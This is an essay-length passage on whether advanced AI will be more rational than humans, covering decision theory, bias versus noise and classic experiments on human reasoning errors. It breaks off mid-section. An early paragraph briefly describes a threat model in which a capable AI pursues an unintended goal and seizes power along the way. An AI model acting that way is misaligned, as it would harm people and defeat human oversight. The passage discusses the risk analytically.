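# Whether Advanced AI Should Be Expected to Be More Rational Than Humans

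## What it means to be rational, and how errors are measured

Rationality means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. Economists long assumed that people are rational, but since about 1970 psychologists have run many experiments in which people depart from rationality in systematic ways. Evolution produced the human mind, whereas engineers design and train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, so AI might lack the causes of human error. It might also pick up errors from the people whose writing and opinions it learns from, or have errors of its own. Whether to expect advanced AI to be more rational than humans depends on which of these happens, and on what "more rational" means.

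How rational advanced AI is affects how well people can predict what it will do. A strong chess program's individual moves are hard to predict, but an observer who knows that it plays to win, and plays well, can predict the result. More generally, the more rational an agent is (anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal or a program), the more an observer can predict from its goals and information alone. Errors make these predictions less reliable, and scattered errors do so more than regular ones, which have a pattern that an observer can learn and allow for.

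*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies this contrast to safety. A capable system could fail by competently pursuing a goal its developers never intended, and might seize power as a step towards it. It could also fail by being a "hot mess", acting in ways that further no goal, and the harm would then look more like an industrial accident.

### Beliefs and actions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguishes two senses of rationality in his essay *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009). Epistemic rationality means making one's beliefs more accurate, and instrumental rationality means achieving what one values. Errors are easier to measure if instrumental rationality is defined slightly more narrowly, as choosing actions that serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. Under this definition, bad luck is not an error. Someone who reads a reliable forecast of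 sunshine, leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked has made no mistake of either kind. Someone who takes an umbrella because a horoscope foretold rain has made an epistemic error but not an instrumental one. A smoker who knows the risks and wants a long life above all else has made an instrumental error but not an epistemic one.

Neither sense covers the choice of goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes its subject as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside which desires are appropriate. An AI system could therefore be highly rational and have appalling goals, and its rationality would then make it more dangerous. Besold and Uckelman, in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), find the minimal account too thin. They object that many AI researchers equate rationality with maximizing some measured quantity, which loses the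 ordinary connection with reasons and reasoning. They have a point about ordinary speech, but the minimal account is more useful for comparing errors, because an observer can apply it without first settling what anyone ought to want.

### Norms for beliefs

To call an answer an error one needs a norm, meaning a rule of logic, probability or decision theory against which to judge it. For beliefs the usual norm is probability theory. Beliefs come in strengths, which philosophers call credences and write as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three axioms for them, which a horse race can illustrate:

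- **Non-negativity.** No credence is below zero, so the least confidence anyone can have in a hopeless horse is 0.
- **Normalisation.** The whole set of possibilities has credence 1, so "either one of these horses wins or none does" gets a 1.
- **Additivity.** Where two claims exclude each other, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the two, so 0.3 for the grey and 0.2 for the bay makes 0.5 that the winner is one of them.

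A person with a credence of 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its denial breaks these axioms, because the two add up to 1.05. Suppose this person buys bets at prices that match these credences, paying $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Together the tickets cost $105 and pay back $100, so the person loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

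The axioms apply to credences at a single moment. When new evidence E comes in, Bayes' rule gives the new credence in a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the credence before the evidence (the "prior"), P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence overall. For example, a bag might contain coins of which one in ten has two heads and the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin, tosses it and gets heads. In 100 draws, about 10 would produce a two-headed coin and 90 a fair one. The two-headed coins would all land heads, as would about 45 of the fair ones. Seeing heads rules out the other 45 cases, and 10 of the 55 left involve a two-headed coin, so the credence that this coin has two heads should rise from 10% to 10/55, or about 18%. A second head from the same coin would raise it to about 31%.

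In the example, the contents of the bag supply the prior, but often nothing does. After seeing a hundred black ravens and none of any other colour, most people would grow more confident that the next one will be black. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some priors that satisfy every axiom would instead make an agent less confident, so two agents can both follow the rules and still disagree.

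### Norms for choices

For actions the usual norm is expected utility theory. An outcome's utility is a number for how good it is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an option is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam.

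- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two options, so the traveller either prefers one of two cities or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences run in a line and never in a circle, so a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam also prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.
- **Continuity.** Some gamble between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one, so the traveller might be indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.
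- **Independence.** Mixing the same third option into both sides leaves a preference as it was, so the traveller also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent ranks every option by expected utility. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, the traveller's indifference means that Bangkok's utility must be 0.75, since 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam's utility is 1 and Cardiff's is 5, Bangkok's is 4, and the traveller's choices are the same. Calling an AI system an expected-utility maximiser therefore describes the pattern of its preferences, and the system need not contain a table of utilities.

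The best-known argument for transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss (a "money pump"). Completeness has weaker support, since many philosophers doubt that rationality requires anyone to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. People would cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill, accepting a small risk of death for a small gain. This supports continuity even when one of the outcomes is death, although few of the same people say they would stake their lives for $10.

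### Coherence and accuracy

All these axioms concern coherence, the consistency of an agent's judgments with one another. Coherence applies to plain beliefs as well as to numerical judgments. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of someone who holds the inconsistent beliefs that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. Accuracy, by contrast, is the agreement of a judgment with the world.

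An agent can be coherent without being accurate, and the reverse. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) illustrates this with beliefs about HIV. A person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent but disastrously wrong. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and delayed treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. A person who is 99.9% sure that HIV does cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does not, is incoherent because the probabilities add up to 100.9%, but would have started the treatment programme.

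There is nevertheless a mathematical link between the two. Any incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate however the facts turn out. Go back to the person with 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, and score accuracy by the squared distance of each credence from the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so that a lower total is better. The coherent pair 0.725 and 0.275 wins either way:

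| Credences | Total error if the claim is true | Total error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.30 (incoherent) | 0.1525 | 1.0525 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 (coherent) | 0.15125 | 1.05125 |

The gain is tiny, though, and it comes only from moving to the right coherent neighbour. Other coherent pairs may be far worse, as the HIV case shows. Evidence from people also suggests that coherence and accuracy are only loosely connected. *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016) surveyed economists about PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer, and found that those whose answers were consistent had no more accurate beliefs than the others. The survey covers one profession and one topic, but it shows that consistency does not automatically bring accuracy. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of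 Science, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that beyond a certain point, changes to a way of thinking that make its judgments more accurate often make them less coherent.

Testing AI systems for coherence is still useful in practice because, unlike testing for accuracy, it doesn't require an answer key. Researchers can therefore also test forecasts of events that have not happened yet, and preferences, which may have no correct answers.

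### Bias and noise

Answers can be inaccurate because of bias, which is a systematic departure in a predictable direction, or noise, which is unsystematic scatter. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate bias with a team of friends at a shooting arcade whose shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, so that anyone could predict where the next one will go. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who did the most to make biases famous, told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that he became interested in noise when he saw how widely insurance underwriters differed in judging the same thing.

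The arithmetic is simple. Bias is the average answer minus the truth. Variance, the usual measure of noise, is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. The average squared error is then the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose the truth is 100 and an agent answers the same question twice:

| Answers | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
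| 110 and 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 90 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 and 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The agents in the first two rows are equally far off, but their errors need different remedies. Averaging answers of 90 and 110 gives the right result, while averaging 110 and 110 leaves the error unchanged. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled repeated answers from OpenAI's model o4-mini to a set of hard science questions. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers pooled, and the bias did not change.

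They also define a measure, error-incoherence, as the share of total error that comes from variance. In the table it is 0 in the first row, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Because it is a share, it can rise while performance improves. If a model's squared bias falls from 90 to 10 while its variance grows from 10 to 30, its total error falls from 100 to 40, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.75. Despite the similar name, error-incoherence is different from incoherence in the earlier sense. A model that answered 0.75 and 0.30 every time would have an error-incoherence of zero, but its credences would still violate the probability axioms.

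### What a comparison has to specify

People and machines cannot be ranked on a single scale of rationality. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but nobody considers it more rational than its owner. A comparison has to specify the task and the norm, and for norms of choice it must also specify the agent's goals. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about the payoff should accept any offer above zero. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, report that chimpanzees sometimes play this way, while people sometimes depart from it for the sake of fairness. The chimpanzees count as more rational only if fairness is not among the players' goals.

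Judging whether an agent is rational also depends on how much time, memory and computing power it has. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) found no agreed definition of a rational agent in AI research, and part of the disagreement is about these limits. The paper draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who distinguishes perfect rationality, which always maximises expected utility, from more modest goals such as "bounded optimality", the best that a machine can do within its actual limits. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end, for example, would run out of time before it found the perfect move. Psychologists apply a similar standard, resource rationality, to people with limited time and memory. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also call for "species-fair" tests, which allow for the constraints on each side, since a poor score may reflect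 an ill-suited test and not a lack of ability. It would be unfair, for instance, to compare a model that may write pages of working with a student who has ten seconds and no pencil.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the recent evidence on machine errors concerns large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. In pretraining, developers run a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) over an enormous collection of text, most of it by people, and adjust the numbers so that the network predicts each next piece better. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers then fine-tune it by training it on examples of good replies, asking people which of several replies they prefer, and making the preferred kind more likely. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens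 behaviour that earns a reward, on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a test. This produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and usually do better when they can write more steps.

Each stage of training rewards something different. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for the next word, so where people commonly make a mistake, it rewards the model for giving that mistake a high probability. Training on approval rewards whatever the raters like. Training on checkable answers rewards being right, but only on tasks where answers can be checked. None of these stages, in its usual form, scores a model on whether its beliefs and preferences satisfy the axioms.

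## The reasoning errors found in people

Most of the famous experiments on human error come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. From the early 1970s they compared people's answers with the norms of probability and, later, of expected utility. They explained the errors by proposing that people answer hard questions with heuristics, shortcuts that use little information and usually give a good enough answer. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) compared this to judging distance by eye. Distant objects look less sharp than near ones, so blur is a useful cue, but people overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when the air is very clear. These errors are biases rather than noise because the weather determines their direction.

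### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist, 85% of the undergraduates chose the feminist bank teller.

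This answer is wrong whatever Linda is like, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women who fit the description are bank tellers, then at most 5 in 100 are feminist bank tellers. Under the probability axioms, the credence that Linda is a bank teller must equal the credence that she is a feminist bank teller plus the credence that she is a non-feminist one, and neither can be negative. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

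Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to "representativeness", the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype. Linda resembles a feminist much more than a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the fit even though it narrows the possibilities. When other students ranked a longer list of statements by how well Linda fitted each one, their average ranking correlated at 0.98 with the ranking by probability.

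An obvious objection is that people might read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tried a series of other versions, partly to rule this out:

| Version | People | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements by probability (no training in statistics) | 88 | 89% |
| Rank eight statements by probability (doctoral students in decision science) | 32 | 85% |
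| Pick the more probable of two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Pick one statement to bet on, for a possible $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

The wording clearly matters, but more than half of participants still answered incorrectly when the question spelled out "whether or not". In another test, 58 students read a correct argument (every feminist bank teller is a bank teller) and an incorrect one (Linda resembles a feminist more), and 65% found the incorrect one more convincing. One participant, after conceding the rule, explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

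Expertise in the subject did not help either. Practising internists read about a patient with a blood clot in the lung and ranked her likely symptoms. Partial paralysis is rare in such patients and shortness of breath is common, yet most internists ranked having both as more likely than having partial paralysis. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91% made this error. When the researchers asked 62 of them how they had read the symptoms, 60 said they had taken each to be one among several, so the result is not explained by their reading "partial paralysis" as ruling out other symptoms. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* points out that the error could do harm, since an obstetrician who overestimates the chance that a whole series of events will go well might delay a necessary caesarean.

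### Base rates and the mammography problem

Judging by resemblance also leads people to neglect base rates, meaning how common something is before considering the particular case. In an experiment from the 1974 paper, people read short descriptions of professionals and estimated the probability that each was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds should have differed between the two conditions by a factor of more than five, but the estimates were essentially the same. One description, of a capable married man of 30 called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession. People should therefore have answered 70% or 30%, as they did when they had no description, but they answered 50%.

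The best-known test of base rates comes from medicine. In the version that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, analyse, 1% of forty-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have it and for 9.6% of those who do not. What is the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer? Bayes' rule gives:

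P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. About 95 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive. So only 8 of the about 103 positive results come from women with cancer.

The physician David Eddy asked a group of doctors almost the same question, and 95 out of 100 gave an answer between 70% and 80%. They had apparently confused the probability of a positive test given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive test. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004) note in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* that Eddy's survey was informal, but they describe more careful ones with similar results. At Harvard Medical School, researchers asked 60 doctors and students about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.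 The right answer is about 2% if the test catches every case. Eleven people gave that answer, and 27 said 95%. In Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's own study of German medical students and interns, most of whom had taken a biostatistics course, only 18% of answers to problems of this form were correct.

*Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* reports that 48 practising doctors, given the numbers as percentages, were right in 10% of cases across four diseases. One of them, a 59-year-old clinic director, added the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, got 90%, and told the interviewer, "You should test my daughter; she studies medicine." On the mammography problem, *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999) reports that 8% of doctors were right with percentages and 46% with counts of women. The doctors' estimates were very noisy as well as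 biased, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer notes that they ranged from 1% to 90% for a positive mammogram.

The errors found in the 1980s and 1990s still appear in more recent research. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 76% of participants, who included doctors, medical students and laypeople, failed to work out such a probability. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems to 30 doctors and 56 students of psychology or medicine. On the breast cancer problem, 69% of the doctors and 91% of the students were wrong. The problem had four possible answers, so blind guessing would have been wrong only 75% of the time. The students did worse than chance because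 a particular wrong answer attracted them. The sample is small, but participants also rated their confidence, and on average they were more confident in their wrong answers than someone who simply didn't know would be.

Doctors may also start from the wrong base rate, in which case even perfect arithmetic would give them the wrong answer. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* surveyed 414 family doctors in Istanbul. Their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before any test was 10%, while the evidence pointed to 0.2%.

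These errors can harm patients. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage describe an AIDS counsellor who told a low-risk client that about 0.1% of men like him have HIV and that the test is 99.9% accurate for both infected and uninfected people. The client asked how likely he was to have HIV if he tested positive, and the counsellor said 99.9%. The right answer was about 50%, because out of 1,000 such men, about one is infected and tests positive, and about one of the 999 others tests positive by mistake.

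### Anchoring and overconfidence

In another experiment from the 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. The participants then gave their own estimates. The median was 25% in a group that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% in a group that saw it stop at 65. Everyone could see that the number was arbitrary, and payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. People start from whatever value is at hand and adjust it too little.

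People can also supply the anchor themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. Those who saw the numbers in descending order gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw them in ascending order gave a median of 512. Presumably they multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that anchoring helps to explain why plans often overrun. A plan succeeds only if every step does, but people's estimates of the whole plan's chance of success stay too close to the probability of a single step. In one study, most participants preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on drawing one once from a bag that was 50% red. The probability of seven red draws in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, which is lower than the 50% chance of the single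 draw.

People tend to be overconfident when they estimate ranges. Researchers ask them for a range with a 1% chance that the true value lies below it and a 1% chance that it lies above. If people were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right, 2% of true values would fall outside their ranges. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, about 30% did. Experts were overconfident too, and scoring rules that rewarded honest ranges did not eliminate the problem.

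However, how overconfident people appear depends on how the question is asked. In one comparison, people named values that they thought the truth had a 10% chance of lying beyond, but it lay beyond them 24% of the time, which shows overconfidence. Other people were shown the same values and asked to state the odds. They were too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman also attributed this to anchoring. People naming a value start from their best guess and stay too close to it, whereas people stating odds start closer to fifty-fifty.

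### Wason's selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason tested logic instead of probability. He gave people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides showed a D, another letter, a 3 and a 7. He asked which cards they had to turn over to find out whether the following rule held for these four: if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other.

The answer is the D and the 7. A D with anything but a 3 on its back would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D on its back. Turning over the 3 is useless, since the rule allows any letter on its back. Most people choose the D alone or the D and the 3. This means they look for cards that fit the rule and overlook the 7, which could break it.

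Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments, 104 of which used abstract rules like this one. In those, 39% chose the D and the 3, 36% chose the D alone, and only 19% were right. The 19% overstates how many people succeeded, because the percentages leave out everyone whose selection was not among the four most common. In one experiment, about 6% of all 351 participants found the right pair. People did far better when they had to look for someone breaking a social rule, such as a minimum age for drinking beer, and 64% were right. This difference has led to a long argument about what the human mind evolved to do.

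The errors again have a pattern. Ragni and colleagues simulated each experiment 10,000 times, assuming that people decide about each card separately, and found that the real selections were more predictable than the simulated ones. This is evidence against every theory in which people decide about the cards one by one. Psychologists agree far more on which cards people select than on why they select them. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task, which they called embarrassing for the field.

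### Framing and prospect theory

The experiments so far concern beliefs and evidence. Choices can go wrong too. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that is expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes:

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are: 28% |
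| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: 78% |

Saving 200 out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die, so both rows describe the same choice. A preference that changes with the description cannot serve a stable set of goals. University teachers and doctors showed the same reversal.

Tversky and Kahneman explained such results with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979 as a description of how people choose and not as advice. Prospect theory replaces both the utilities and the probabilities of expected utility theory. For a gamble that yields x with probability p and y with probability q, its formula is:

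Value = w(p) × v(x) + w(q) × v(y)

The function v measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, rather than as final states. Losses count for more than equal gains (loss aversion). For example, if losses count double and we ignore the theory's other features, a coin toss to win $150 or lose $100 has a value of 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25, so a person would refuse it even though it gains $25 on average. The curve of v also flattens as gains or losses grow, so the difference between $10 and $20 feels larger than that between $110 and $120. This explains the disease problem. Saving 200 lives feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain option, while 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble.

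The function w replaces probabilities with decision weights. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones, and they treat certainty as special. Consider two choices from the 1981 paper, where one participant in ten played for real money:

- **With certainty.** 78% preferred $30 for sure to an 80% chance of $45.
- **Without certainty.** 58% preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30.

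No utilities fit both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring the sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45 means that u(30) is greater than 0.8 × u(45). Preferring a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30 means that 0.2 × u(45) is greater than 0.25 × u(30), and multiplying both sides by four gives the opposite of the first inequality. The pattern violates the independence axiom, because each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the matching option in the first pair and a 75% chance of nothing. Different people answered the two questions, but a population with consistent preferences would have split about the same way both times.

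The description also affected people's choices here. A third group played a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a choice between $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began. Their overall odds were the same as in the choice without certainty, yet 74% took the $30, even though it was certain only for players who reached the second stage.

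Such habits can cost money. When people faced two decisions at once, 73% chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices, which almost nobody made, give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined figures to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

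### Which effects replicate

Since about 2011, many well-known findings in psychology have failed to replicate when other laboratories tested them with larger samples, but most of the effects above have held up well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) reports the first Many Labs project, which repeated tests of 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. The usual measure of an effect's size is d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Anchoring was larger than in the original study on all four questions. The framing effect in the disease problem also replicated, but at roughly half its original size, with a d of about 0.6 instead of 1.13.

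Prospect theory has passed an even more direct test. *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk* (Ruggeri and colleagues, 2020) repeated the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the items, though some effects were weaker than before. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates and found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains on average.

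The effects that failed to replicate are mostly subtler influences on behaviour. Klein and colleagues found no sign that a glimpse of money makes people more favourable to the existing social system. Their later project, *Many Labs 2* (2018), failed to find "incidental" anchoring, in which a number that merely appears nearby, such as in a product's name, supposedly shifts an estimate. Anchoring therefore seems to require that people consider the number, as they did with the wheel. The best-known failure is ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. Hagger and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, found an effect size (d) of just 0.04 across 23 laboratories.

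### Who makes fewer errors, and what helps

More intelligent people make some of these errors less often, but make others almost as often as anyone else. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared students' answers with their scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test that correlates highly with intelligence tests. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), they list Wason's task among those on which students with higher scores do better. But anchoring and "myside bias", the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of one's own opinions, were nearly unrelated to the scores.

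When each student saw only one wording of the disease problem, those with high scores were about as susceptible to framing as the rest, but they were more consistent than the rest when students saw both wordings. Stanovich and West argue that intelligence helps people apply a rule once they notice they need it, and that people who see a single wording have no cue that they need the rule.

The habit of checking one's first answer also helps. The Cognitive Reflection Test measures it with three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Hefter and colleagues found that people who did better on this test also did better on the diagnosis problems. Senior doctors and specialists also outperformed junior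 doctors, but the doctors as a group did not significantly outperform the students.

Training works best when the problem makes clear which rule to use. Among people who rated the two statements about Linda side by side, 82% of untrained students and 36% of graduates with statistics courses broke the rule. The groups differed in more than their training, so the courses may not explain the whole gap. Doctoral students with advanced courses did hardly better than beginners on the list of eight statements, where the overlap was harder to spot. Feedback can help on Wason's task. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarises the journal version of Ragni and colleagues' analysis, which found that people who learned how they had done switched to looking for cards that could break the rule.

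The most encouraging evidence comes from *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015), in which people played a computer game or watched a video that explained several biases, including anchoring. The games, which also gave personal feedback, cut bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months or more later. That is a large reduction for a single session, though most of the bias could still remain.

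Paying people for correct answers helps much less. When people bet on statements about Linda instead of judging how likely they were, the error rate fell to 56%, but payment did not reduce anchoring, and the pair of choices that gave up $10 stayed popular when the stakes were real. These sums may have been too small to motivate people, a possibility Enke and colleagues (2023) tested in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi, some of whom could earn more than a month's income for correct answers. The tasks included anchoring, base rates and Wason's cards. With the highest stakes, the students took 40% longer but did only slightly better or no better, so lack of effort explains little of the error.

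## How far people can be called irrational

Few researchers doubt that people give the answers described above, but many dispute whether those answers make people irrational. Some philosophers argue that a creature must be mostly rational to have beliefs at all. Others argue that people's considered judgments set the norms of rationality, so people cannot systematically fall short of them. Some psychologists argue that the experimenters applied the wrong norm or asked confusing questions. The outcome of this dispute affects how rational a machine would have to be to count as more rational than people.

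### Whether believers must be rational

Suppose a traveller notices that villagers use a certain word whenever it rains, and concludes that the word means "rain". The traveller is assuming that the villagers are usually right about the weather. If they might be wrong every time, the word could just as well mean "sunshine". The philosopher Donald Davidson generalized this into the principle of charity: to understand what people say and believe, an interpreter has to assume that most of their beliefs are true and fit together.

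Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, went further. He held that describing people in terms of beliefs and desires means treating them as fully rational, with the beliefs they ought to have given their senses and their past. When people contradict themselves, no coherent description of their beliefs exists. His view leaves open whether people are rational, but it implies that no experiment could show them drawing irrational conclusions, because drawing a conclusion means forming a belief, and on his view an irrational creature has no beliefs.

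In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), the philosopher Stephen Stich objects that we ascribe irrational beliefs to people all the time without any trouble. In one version of Wason's task, some participants said they needed to see only one card to test a rule. The experimenters then had them uncover a second card, which broke the rule. They agreed that the second card made the rule false, but still insisted that they had needed to see only the first. In another experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told some that they were doing very well and others that they were doing badly. The researchers later admitted that they had made up this feedback, and showed each person the sheet that had assigned them to a group. People who had been praised still rated their ability higher than people who had been criticized. We can easily understand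 what these people believe, although they shouldn't believe it.

Stich thinks we can interpret others only if they resemble us. We can ascribe a mistake to someone if we can imagine making it ourselves, and interpretation fails only when we can't. This would explain why a blatant contradiction usually means we have misunderstood the speaker, a fact Dennett had counted in favour of his own view. Davidson also thought believers must resemble their interpreters, but he argued further that most of our beliefs must be true, because an all-knowing interpreter could understand us only by sharing most of them. Stich replies that this begs the question, because if most of our beliefs were false, the all-knowing interpreter might fail to understand us.

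In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed a weaker requirement than perfect rationality. Believers must draw some, but not all, of the useful conclusions that follow from their beliefs, and must sometimes remove a contradiction when one arises. Full consistency is out of reach. Checking a set of beliefs about 100 simple claims by going through every combination of true and false would mean examining 2¹⁰⁰ cases. A computer that examined a trillion cases a second would take about 40 billion years.

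Cherniak's requirement is plausible, and people can easily meet it while making the errors found in the experiments. People who rank "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" need many sensible beliefs about banks and feminists to make that mistake. The principle of charity rules out a creature that is wrong about nearly everything, but the psychologists' results don't imply that people are anything like that.

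### Competence and performance

A tired speaker may say "the keys to the cabinet is missing" and correct it a moment later. Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, which is the speaker's knowledge of the rules, from performance, which is what the speaker says. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that errors of reasoning are always errors of performance.

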